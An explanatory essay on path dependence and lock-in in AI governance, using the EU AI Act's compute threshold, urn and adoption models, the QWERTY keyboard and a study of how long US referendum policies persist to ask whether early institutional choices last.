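# Path dependence in AI governance: whether early institutional choices fix later outcomes, and how far ahead to plan

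## What path dependence and lock-in mean

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier choices or events that could easily have gone differently. Economists developed the idea to explain how technologies and industries evolve, and political scientists then used it to explain why welfare states, legal traditions and other institutions last. It is now relevant to AI governance, meaning the laws, agencies, treaties and voluntary commitments people use to try to steer artificial intelligence. Governments are writing their first rules for AI while the technology changes from month to month. Some of those rules may shape what governments can do decades from now, while others may have no lasting effect.

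For example, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure computation. This kind of legal trigger is called a compute threshold.

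The EU's computation threshold could easily have been ten times higher. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating draft dated 28 November 2023, set it at 10^26 and added a separate trigger of 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Nine days later the negotiators had provisionally settled on 10^25 and made the number of business users one of several criteria for officials to weigh, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). Within days, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) objected that even 10^25 was too high, since to his knowledge only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. A US presidential executive order had set the threshold for its reporting duty at 10^26, a contrast noted in Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting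 the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*.

Three things would have to be true for that factor of ten to matter in 2073. First, the number itself, an office whose habits formed around it, or foreign laws that copied it would still have to be having an effect. Second, the world with 10^25 would have to differ from the one that 10^26 would have produced. If European officials would have moved either figure to the same place by 2030, and nothing else had developed around it by then, the choice would have had no lasting effect. Third, what the number measures would still have to matter, which is far from certain. Both the European and the American threshold count only training computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a capability which takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more computation while answering.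 Increasingly powerful models could therefore fall below the threshold even if the law never changed.

### Institutions and path dependence

An institution is a durable set of rules, or an organisation that makes or enforces them. Examples include the AI Act, any treaty, and the AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. People who design institutions often hope for path dependence. For example, in its November 2023 draft, the Council of the European Union expected the AI Office to become an international reference point because it would be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

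Writers use "path dependence" for both a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that history matters, for example that a country's AI law today depends on what it was last year. This is nearly always true, so it predicts very little. The strong claim is that a choice reinforces itself, with each step along a path making the next more likely. The contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats is a standard example. Rental shops that saw more VHS rentals stocked more VHS tapes, their customers then bought VHS players, and the lead grew. Some economists answer that VHS suited buyers better, for instance because its tapes recorded for longer, and would have won even from behind. If they are right, the early lead did not decide the outcome, and the case is not an example of path dependence. Any claim of path dependence therefore includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise,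 which is usually the hardest part to prove.

A rule's survival is weak evidence of lock-in by itself, as the AI Act's compute threshold shows. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, even after the Digital Omnibus amendments, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Few people were defending it as up to date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, that the Commission had not committed to doing so, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

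History mattered here, because a figure from one week of bargaining in 2023 still determined in mid-2026 which companies owed extra duties. Showing that the choice also reinforced itself would require evidence that having the number in place had made it harder to replace, perhaps because companies had built their compliance work around it and lobbied to keep it. The record would look the same if the Commission had been too busy with other tasks to change the number.

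### Lock-in

Lock-in is strong path dependence. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it for a particular feature of the world at a particular time. The feature is locked in at that time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and significantly less uncertain afterwards, when only a much smaller set of possibilities still has a non-trivial probability.

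Suppose five arrangements for controlling the most powerful AI systems each have a 20 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run. A treaty then comes into force that raises the chances of two of them to 48 per cent each and leaves the other three sharing the remaining 4 per cent. By this definition the treaty has locked something in, even though nobody can say which of the two likelier arrangements will prevail, and neither may exist yet.

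Other writers define lock-in differently. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the word to processes that make choices difficult to reverse, and *What is lock-in?* applies it to any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time. Both definitions are closer to ordinary speech. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill explains why he thinks the definition by uncertainty is the best available.

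MacAskill's main reason is that a society can be locked in even if its leaders could change it. Suppose a government holds power indefinitely with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Its leaders could call free elections at any time, but they never do because they like the society they have made. MacAskill considers this a central case of lock-in. A definition that requires change to be impossible, as the word "lock-in" suggests, would exclude this case, but the definition by uncertainty includes it because it depends only on how likely the society is to change.

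The same distinction applies, on a much smaller scale, to the compute threshold. The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that does not reopen the whole statute, and Article 51 obliges it to do so when the number needs amending to reflect the state of the art. But if each successive Commission found a reason to leave the number alone, the power to change it would make no difference to any company above or below the threshold.

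MacAskill also objects that definitions based on stability require someone to decide how much a society can change and still count as the same. Under a loose standard, almost anything counts as locked in, but a strict one misses a society that swings forever between boom and bust within a narrow range. A strict standard also misses turning points. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after superintelligent AI arrives. The winner's form of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still affect how the long-run future goes.

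This broad definition gives no cut-off for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" fall, and MacAskill accepts that no sharp boundary separates lock-in from weaker path dependence. Another difficulty is that uncertainty can fall merely because somebody has learned something, rather than because the world has changed. If a forecaster discovered that every rich country was always going to license its largest AI models, the forecaster's uncertainty would fall sharply, but no choice would have locked anything in. Treating lock-in as a kind of path dependence excludes such cases, because path dependence requires that the outcome could easily have been different.

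### Persistence, irreversibility and inefficiency

A choice can be persistent, irreversible or inefficient without being the other two. People who worry about lock-in tend to have in mind all three together, in a bad arrangement that lasts and that nobody can undo.

The side of the road a country drives on is persistent, but it can be changed at a cost, as Sweden showed in 1967, and hardly anyone thinks one side is better than the other. The public release of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. The release may still be sensible, and its effects may not persist if people move on to better models within a year or two. An inefficient choice can be both short-lived and easy to reverse. For example, an agency might introduce a reporting form that duplicates an existing one, then withdraw it within six months after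 complaints.

Claims about lock-in also depend on what is supposed to persist. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set the 10^26 threshold, lasted until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order still set a precedent by showing that a government can run a reporting system that counts computation and that cloud providers can take part. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested how accurate such reports would be if a company tried to cheat. If the argument is right, one of the order's effects outlasted it, and a count of repealed and surviving laws would miss that effect.

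### Near-term, middle-term and long-term

Near-term governance addresses AI as it is now. Middle-term governance addresses more capable AI that recognisable institutions, such as courts, regulators and parliaments, still handle. Long-term governance aims at outcomes that last for generations or longer. The first two terms refer to what AI can do and the third to how long an effect lasts, rather than to periods on a calendar. Work on current AI can therefore also be long-term governance if it aims at outcomes that last for generations.

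The usual talk of two camps, one "near-term" and one "long-term", hides this. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI ethics were using the two words for at least four things at once, and separated them into dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether the work concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
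- Certainty: whether it sticks to well-understood problems or takes on speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether it covers harms of every size or gives priority to the very largest.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two concern time, while the last two are closer to motives, because they help explain why a researcher picks one problem over another. The more extreme a possible harm is, the more speculative it tends to be.

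Conflating the dimensions has led people to argue past one another. In an example from Prunkl and Whittlestone, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten human existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date, as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out. The real disagreement was over how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

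Separating capabilities from impacts is useful for thinking about path dependence because it lets us consider the long-lasting effects of present-day systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that rely on large amounts of data will affect privacy norms in the long run. Both questions arise even if AI advances no further. They describe most of their own research as being about the medium- to long-term impacts of near- to medium-term capabilities, an area they chose mainly because others had neglected it.

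Buildings and power supplies are a more tangible case, because a power station built for today's AI models can easily outlive them by decades. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a McKinsey projection that demand from the world's data centres will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts by 2030. They argue that AI's wider environmental harms come mainly from its integration into social, economic and physical infrastructure, and that some of these harms may be irreversible, though they say the risk is hard to quantify.

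Definitions based on calendar years also go out of date. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave the state of different sectors in five to ten years as an example of "medium-term" impacts. Counted from 2020, that window runs from 2025 to 2030, which most people would now call the present. A definition based on capability adjusts as the technology advances, but people can still disagree about how fast it is advancing.

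### Two questions

Do early choices about AI last? If they do, is that a reason to concentrate on the next few years, or to plan for a much longer future? The second question needs its own answer, because the fact that a rule will last doesn't by itself show that the people making it should plan for the long run.

Go back to December 2023, and suppose the negotiators had known for certain that whatever they wrote would still be shaping European AI policy in 2073. One of them might have decided that no later week would matter as much as this one, and put every hour into fitting the text to the companies and models of the day. Another might have decided that any number chosen with GPT-4 in mind would be absurd by 2073, and fought over who could change it and how. (There was a real dispute of this sort. The Council's draft let the Commission update the threshold through implementing acts, which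 give member states more of a say, and the final law uses delegated acts.)

Both negotiators believe the same forecast about persistence. They disagree about whether anyone in 2023 could tell which wording would serve people better in 2073, and about whether there would be another good chance to rewrite the rule. If nobody could tell, the consequences over fifty years can't help anyone choose between 10^25 and 10^26, and it makes sense to compare what each would do over the next few years. But if someone could judge even roughly which wording was better, the effects over those fifty years might outweigh everything the threshold does in its first five.

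## How early choices reinforce themselves, and how institutions still change

Both negotiators assumed that wording from a single week could still matter fifty years later. The simplest model of how that can happen is a game with coloured balls.

### The urn model

The Pólya urn is a mathematical model that starts with one red ball and one black ball in an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, suggests thinking of the balls as institutions that a society adds one at a time, with one colour for market solutions and the other for bureaucratic ones.

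The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. After another red it is 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what a fair coin would give. Two reds and a black can come up in three different orders, each with a probability of 1/12, for a total of 1/4. By symmetry, one red and two blacks also has a chance of 1/4, as does three blacks. After three draws, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two, three or four red balls out of five. The possible totals remain equally likely however many draws follow, so an urn of 100 balls is as likely to have 1 red ball as 50 or 99.

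The long-run share of red can therefore be anything, but the early draws largely settle it. The first draw moves red's share from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33. Later draws are just as random, but once the urn holds 1,000 balls, each one moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share also has no tendency to return to the middle. If 70 per cent of the balls are red, the next ball has a 70 per cent chance of being red, so on average the share stays where it is.

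Franchini (2025) notes in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that the urn's draws have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked uniformly at random before the first toss. Early luck creates the final share in the urn, while the coin's share is fixed from the start. This is a problem for historians because nobody could tell the two processes apart by watching, even over thousands of runs. An experimenter could do so by adding five red balls to the urn, which would change the later draws, whereas adding heads to the record of tosses would not change the coin.

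Suppose a country introduced public pensions early and later built many other public welfare programmes. The pensions may have made the later programmes more likely, or voters may have favoured such programmes all along. Historians can't test these explanations by experiment, so they need other evidence, such as records of why people supported the later programmes.

### When the leader gains more than its share

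In Pólya's urn, a colour's chance of being drawn is proportional to its number of balls. Suppose it is proportional to the square of that number instead, and the urn starts with one red and one blue ball. After a first red draw, the odds on red are four to one, and if red keeps coming up they rise to nine to one, then sixteen to one. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities without end gives about a 54 per cent chance that the first colour drawn also comes up on every later draw. In the ordinary Pólya urn, that probability is zero.

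The losing colour may come up a few more times, but it eventually stops. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, explain this by treating each colour as growing independently. A colour with k balls gains its next one after an average of 1/k² minutes. The average waits are 1 minute, then 1/4, then 1/9 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to only about 1.64 minutes. Each colour would therefore acquire infinitely many balls in a finite time, and chance decides which does so first. At that moment the other colour has only a finite number, and it never gains another.

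With the proportional rule, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so both colours keep gaining balls. Suppose instead that a colour's chance is proportional to its number of balls raised to some power. If the power is above 1, one colour takes all but finitely many draws, and if it is below 1, the shares even out regardless of the early draws.

A small lead can decide the outcome even in a large urn. Under the squared rule, a colour with 5,029 balls out of 10,000, a lead of 58, has about an 84 per cent chance of taking over. This figure comes from a formula that Gottfried and Grosskinsky report, which is exact only in the limit of very large urns.

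*The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement* (2026) studies two urns in which each draw depends sometimes on the balls in both urns and sometimes only on those in its own. The paper builds on an earlier proof that a colour can take over one urn without taking over the other. That proof refuted mathematicians' conjecture that any such link, however weak, would let a single colour take over both. Similarly, two countries that only occasionally copied each other's laws might settle on different rules and keep them.

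Reinforcement alone doesn't make later outcomes depend on early choices. Page describes an urn in which drawing either colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, but one gains so much more that it always dominates in the end. To show that the early choice of a law affected the outcome, a researcher therefore has to show both that the law gained support as it aged and that a rival law could have done the same.

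### Arthur's model of competing technologies

People have reasons for adopting a technology or a law, and *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) includes such reasons in a model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer A while half prefer B. Each picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. The payoff has a fixed part, which reflects the adopter's tastes, and a part that rises with the number of people who have already chosen the same technology, because use leads to improvements.

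Suppose people choose in turn between two technologies, A and B. Each person gets 9 extra points from the one that suits them, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its payoff. While A and B have similar numbers of adopters, everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random, as if decided by a coin toss. But once A is five adopters ahead, its lead is worth 10 points, which outweighs the 9 points by which some people prefer B. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing.

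The critical lead is the strength of people's tastes divided by the value of each earlier adopter, here 9 divided by 2, rounded up to 5. On average, one technology reaches that lead after 25 adopters. A smaller lead improves a technology's chances but doesn't guarantee that it will win. If A is three adopters ahead, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, by the "gambler's ruin" formula that *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) derives for random walks of this kind.

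An observer who knows everyone's tastes and payoffs can predict that one technology will win, but not which one. Changing the outcome through policy also gets harder with time. A small subsidy for B could be enough while the numbers are close, but after A has passed the critical lead and gained another hundred adopters, the subsidy would need to be 200 points larger.

These results depend on payoffs that keep rising as more people adopt a technology. If popularity makes a technology worse, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best sites for dams, people switch to whichever technology is behind and the two share the market. They can also share it if the gains from popularity level off before either is far enough ahead. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely, since people may choose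 a technology because they think others will.

Early cars show how hard it is to apply the model to real events. Petrol, steam and electric cars competed around 1900. Arthur suggests that steam might have been the better technology if engineers had developed it as much, and that petrol gained a decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two designs were temporarily ahead. Page thinks petrol had by far the strongest increasing returns and would have won even if history were rerun a million times. Both think early success led to more success, but they disagree about whether a different start would have changed the outcome.

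### The QWERTY keyboard and three degrees of path dependence

The best-known real case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that struck the paper tended to clash and jam, so Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys to reduce this. Mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals had already found designs that avoided jamming, and some sold machines with a more sensible layout whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

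QWERTY won anyway, by the mid-1890s. David gives three reasons. First, a keyboard was useful only with a typist who knew it, and touch typing began in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY layout. Second, as more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more people a reason to learn the layout. Third, manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply but typists could not easily change their habits, so the manufacturers switched to QWERTY.

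David also claims that the wrong keyboard became the standard. His main evidence is US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had helped patent in 1932. According to David, the typists' extra speed repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reject that claim. In "The Fable of the Keys", an article from 1990, they had argued that Dvorak himself probably had a hand in the Navy experiments and that a later US government test found no case for retraining. Their broader complaint is that writers on path dependence slide between three different claims:

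- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- Second-degree path dependence means that people regret a choice later, but couldn't have known better when they made it.
- Third-degree path dependence means that a better option was known and feasible, and people still failed to take it.

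Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the milder kinds are everywhere. They think the third kind is rare in markets, because a known better option is a chance to make money. They discuss a numerical example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B would be better for everyone once enough people used it. Left to themselves, adopters choose A one after another. But if A and B were sites for new businesses, each with an owner, the owners could pay the first arrivals to come and earn the money back later in rent. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 businesses expected, the owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these payments and the owner of B up to 2,090, so the better site should win.

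A head start can fail. Sony's Betamax went on sale in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the United States for two years. RCA began selling VHS machines with four-hour recording in the summer of 1977, and within months they were outselling Betamax.

An argument for replacing an existing rule has to show something like third-degree path dependence, by identifying an alternative that is available now and is enough of an improvement to justify switching. Showing that the existing rule came about by accident doesn't establish that such an alternative exists.

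An argument for taking care over a new rule only has to show that the choice will last and that people can tell roughly which option is better. If they can't tell, the choice can lead to second-degree regret at most. But the scheme judges outcomes by their total benefits, so a rule that gave one company or party lasting power could count as harmless path dependence if the alternatives had the same total benefits.

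### Why politics might reinforce choices more than markets do

The argument that markets escape inferior outcomes depends on somebody being able to profit from a better option. A developer can do so by owning a site, but nobody can own a constitution, and a politician who works to improve a law can't charge later generations for the benefit. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) accordingly limit their conclusion to private markets, where they find no empirical support for locked-in inferior outcomes, and add that less is known about other settings.

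The political scientist Paul Pierson argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that self-reinforcement should be more common in politics than in markets. He gives four reasons: politics relies centrally on collective action, it is dense with rules, people use authority to increase inequalities of power, and the whole process is complex and opaque. In a 2008 article, *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)*, the transparency group Sunlight Foundation found all four easy to recognise in the US Congress.

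Each of these could make rules last, but a rule can last without reinforcing itself. Suppose a law has a 5 per cent chance of repeal every year, however old it is. It has a 36 per cent chance of surviving for twenty years, and at the end of them it is no safer than on the day it passed. That is inertia. With self-reinforcement, each year in force makes repeal less likely in the next. (A falling repeal rate across many laws wouldn't prove self-reinforcement. Weak laws might simply disappear first and leave the strong ones behind, which is the problem of the urn and the coin again.)

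Collective action can produce either inertia or self-reinforcement. A vote for a new party achieves little unless many others vote for it too, so opponents of a law have to organise, which is difficult. If organising is as hard in the law's first year as in its twentieth, the difficulty produces only inertia. Self-reinforcement begins when a policy creates organised supporters who wouldn't otherwise have existed.

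American health insurance is an example, which Page takes from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. President Franklin Roosevelt won public pensions but not national health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from raising pay but let them offer better benefits, and some began to provide health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect it from other employers, and insurers organised their business around selling to firms. Each of these changes made a different system harder to introduce. The order of events probably mattered too, since wage controls would have had much less effect on health insurance if a national scheme had already existed.

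A dense body of rules also hinders change in two ways. A requirement for a two-thirds majority produces inertia because it is the same obstacle every year. A legal definition becomes more entrenched if later statutes, contracts and court decisions rely on it, because anyone changing it has to deal with them all. Something similar happens inside organisations. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's internal codes and channels of communication to long-lived capital equipment. One can check fairly easily whether a rule is becoming entrenched in this way by counting what depends on it and seeing whether the number is growing.

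Unequal power is the clearest source of self-reinforcement. A party that wins an election can redraw districts, change who may vote or give public money to its allies, and so improve its chances at the next election. But a victory can also drive opponents to organise. This resembles an urn Page describes, in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so the shares always return to half and half. Power therefore reinforces itself when the winners can weaken their opponents faster than the opponents can organise.

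Opacity mostly produces inertia. A firm that makes a bad choice usually loses money and can see that it has, but voters often can't tell whether a disappointing result came from a law, from the way officials applied it or from something unrelated. Mistakes therefore last longer, though opacity alone doesn't make a law harder to repeal as it ages. It makes the other three more dangerous, because people are slow to resist an arrangement whose effects they can't see.

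Pierson gives two further reasons to expect rules to last. Elected politicians have short time horizons, and the designers of political institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. Neither reason shows that rules grow stronger with age, so the case for self-reinforcement in politics rests mainly on power and on the supporters and other rules that build up around a policy.

### Layering, drift, conversion and displacement

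The urn and Arthur's model have the same shape, with an open beginning followed by a path that is very hard to leave. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen thinks this is wrong about politics at both ends. Powerful groups and older institutions already limit the choices at the beginning, and people go on fighting over the rules afterwards. Thelen developed an alternative theory with Wolfgang Streeck in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and with James Mahoney in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). In this theory, institutions can change greatly through small steps, without any crisis. The main ways are these:

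| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add new rules and leave the old ones in place. | In 1974 the US Congress created tax-favoured individual retirement accounts alongside the public pension system. |
| Drift | The text stays the same while the world changes, so the rule achieves something different. | The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009. By 2024 inflation had removed nearly a third of its value. |
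| Conversion | People use an existing rule for a new purpose. | An 1897 German law gave craft associations control over apprenticeships, partly to weaken the labour movement. Trade unions later helped to run the training system that grew out of it. |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones. | In 1970 California stopped requiring proof of a fault such as adultery or cruelty for a divorce, and accepted "irreconcilable differences" instead. |

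Mahoney and Thelen also try to predict which kind of change will occur, based on how easily defenders of a rule can block changes to it and how much freedom people have in interpreting and enforcing it. If changes are easy to block, reformers add layers when there is little freedom. Drift is likelier when there is more freedom, because defenders can prevent an update and officials can let the rule fall behind. If changes are hard to block, rules that leave little freedom tend to be displaced, and rules that leave more tend to be converted.

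Under this theory, whether a law is still in force is a poor test of path dependence. Nobody repealed the American minimum wage, but it bought much less in 2024 than in 2009. The EU's compute threshold could drift in the same way.

Gradual change is still compatible with path dependence. Reformers often add new rules on top of an existing one because it has too many supporters to attack directly, so the earlier choice still limits what they can do. Private retirement accounts, for example, grew up around the US public pension system without removing it. The disagreement is over how far such changes can go. If two countries start with different laws and still differ after decades of small revisions, the early choice had a lasting effect, but if their laws converge, the first laws didn't matter much in the long run.

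### Critical junctures

In Pólya's urn, the early draws matter most because they come when there are few balls. Political scientists look for similar moments in history, which they call critical junctures. These are short periods when unusually many options are open and the choice made has lasting effects. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan brought the idea into political science in 1967, when they argued that conflicts from events such as the Reformation and the Industrial Revolution had given European countries party systems that stayed much the same for generations.

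People living through such a period can often tell that many options are open, because they can see rival drafts, close votes and undecided leaders. The EU's compute threshold was plainly open during the bargaining of late 2023. But nobody can observe at the time whether the choice will have lasting effects.

Hindsight is also a problem, because historians tend to study the moments that turned out to matter. If a country's health policy were wide open on twenty occasions, and two of them led to systems that lasted fifty years, someone who studied only those two would conclude that open moments produce lasting institutions, even though 90 per cent of them did not. In 2007 the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen proposed a partial solution. They define a critical juncture as a period when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. A period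 can therefore qualify even if the old arrangement returns, which lets researchers count the near misses. People at the time still have to estimate how likely their choices are to affect the outcome.

It is also hard to say where a juncture begins. The decisive moment for American health insurance could have been Roosevelt's failure to win a national scheme or the wartime wage controls. The controls had the effect they did partly because there was no national scheme, and Roosevelt's failure had earlier causes too, as every turning point does. The further back an explanation goes, the harder it is to rule out the events in between as causes.

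People at the time can still look for the mechanisms that would make a choice last: whether firms or officials are making investments that pay off only under the new rule, whether other rules are starting to depend on it, and whether it has changed who will make the next decision. These signs can appear within a few years, long before anyone can measure the effect over fifty years. They can also be misleading. Betamax, for example, sold almost unopposed in 1976 but later lost to VHS.

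## How long policies last once adopted

AI laws are too new for anyone to measure their effects over fifty years, but economists have done this for older laws. Zach Freitas-Groff, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, traced more than 800 US state policies that went to close referendums after 1900 and recorded whether each was in force decades later. Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force by more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years, according to the study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*.

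### Close votes as a natural experiment

An old law's survival doesn't show that the vote for it mattered. Suppose voters approve a popular ban on child labour, and the ban is still in force a century later. If they had rejected it, the legislature might have passed the same ban two years afterwards. The vote would then have made a difference for only two years of that century.

Popular proposals are more likely to win a given vote, and more likely to be law decades later whatever happens in that vote, so comparing every proposal that passed with every one that failed doesn't show how much passing itself matters. Freitas-Groff therefore looked only at referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50 per cent. A measure with 50.3 per cent of the vote and one with 49.8 per cent have almost the same support, and rain on polling day could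 have swapped their results. Because chance largely decides which of them passes, the narrow losers show roughly what would have happened to the narrow winners if they had lost. *Credibility and Policy Convergence* uses the same reasoning to study how members of the US House of Representatives voted between 1946 and 1994, treating the winning party in a close election as if it were chosen at random.

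Statisticians call the method regression discontinuity. Even among close votes, a measure that got 52 per cent may have slightly better prospects than one that got 50.1. The researcher therefore fits one line to the failed measures and another to the passed ones, each showing how the chance of being in force later changes with the share of the vote. The gap between the two lines at 50 per cent is the estimated effect of passing. The estimate would be wrong if campaigners could control whether a close vote passed or failed, or if something else changed at exactly 50 per cent.

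After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the narrowly passed policies were in force, against just under 40 per cent of the narrowly failed ones. The gap between the two groups had therefore shrunk from 100 percentage points just after the votes to about 40. Later adoption of failed policies closed about 40 points of the gap, and repeal of passed policies closed about 20. Counting only the passed policies that survived would make the effect of the original votes look about twice as large as it was.

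Freitas-Groff checked whether some laws lasted only because they were too unimportant for anyone to bother with. He rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and also used official forecasts of its effect on the state budget. Neither measure predicted how persistent a policy would be. The results were similar across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing policies. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete increased the estimated persistence, because legislatures often repeal such laws.

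One limit of the study is that its 100-year figure can come only from votes held early in the twentieth century. The study also counts a policy as in force if some version of it is, so it captures close substitutes but could miss looser ones. For example, a state that rejected a welfare rule for farm animals might later pass a law to shrink the farming industry. Freitas-Groff thinks such substitution is too rare to matter much, because it should be more common in some subjects than in others, yet the results hardly differ between subjects. Close votes may also be unrepresentative. In his simulations, the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55 per cent support, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually.

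### Why the gap shrinks early and then levels off

Most defeated proposals that eventually become law do so within a few years or decades, while their campaigners are still organised and can try again.

After the first few decades, the gap hardly changes. Freitas-Groff attributes this to people losing interest. Issues tend to reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high, so interest usually drops afterwards, just as an exceptionally hot day is usually followed by a cooler one. Few people then try to repeal a measure that passed or revive one that failed.

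An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the curve. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in each of the first five years that somebody reopens the question, and a 0.3 per cent chance in each later year. Suppose also that reopening it removes the effect of the first vote, because people then decide based on current opinion. The first vote would still make a difference in 59 per cent of cases after five years, 56 per cent after twenty and 44 per cent after a hundred.

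The shape of the curve doesn't prove this explanation, because the gap would also level off if laws gained supporters as they aged. Freitas-Groff looked for this and found no evidence that passing a policy changed people's minds or built support for it over time, and only slight signs that it led to stronger versions of the policy or to a backlash. But policies had less lasting effects if they affected more people directly or had received more news coverage before the election season, as one would expect if attention leads people to reopen old decisions.

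These results fit poorly with theories in which adopting a policy gives people a reason to defend it. *Policy Persistence*, by Coate and Morris, sets out one such theory, in which a government favours one sector of the economy and firms can move into it. Suppose the policy is worth 12 to a firm in the favoured sector, moving there costs 10, and the two sectors are otherwise equally profitable. A firm that hasn't moved would gain 2 if the policy were introduced, so it would spend at most 2 on lobbying for it. A firm that has already moved can't recover the 10, so it would spend up to 12 to keep the policy. If persuading the politicians costs 5, the policy survives wherever it already exists but is never introduced anywhere else.

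The failed referendums suggest that the explanation is usually simpler: attention fades, which is why both approvals and rejections last. More than 60 per cent of the narrowly rejected policies were still not in force a century later, and a subsidy that never existed can't have drawn any firms into a sector. Rejecting a ban is different, since the industry that escaped it may grow and become better at defending itself.

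These votes therefore give little support to Pierson's theory that self-reinforcement is especially common in politics, though they are not an ideal test of it. An average over 800 policies could hide a few that built up powerful supporters, and many referendum measures don't create an organisation or an industry. US federal agencies are a better test. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2018) studies those created between 1946 and 1997, and finds that the risk of termination is highest about five years after founding. The later fall in risk could mean that older agencies have more supporters, or only that the weakest agencies close first. Politicians were also less likely to close agencies when the deficit was high or when the two parties shared control of government, which suggests that the cost of closing an agency and the need for agreement between the parties protected some of them.

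If a law reinforces itself, reformers should hurry, because it will become harder to change over time. But if people have merely stopped thinking about it, a scandal could make it as easy to change after thirty years as it ever was. Fading attention also gives small groups a lot of influence, because the law then depends heavily on which proposals someone bothers to make. Freitas-Groff estimates that running a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by around 60 percentage points, compared with about 40 for winning a vote on a proposal already on the ballot. The second figure is lower because a proposal already on the ballot has backers who may try again if it loses. The 60-point estimate relies on the strong assumption that winning has the same effect on a campaign's first attempt as on any later one.

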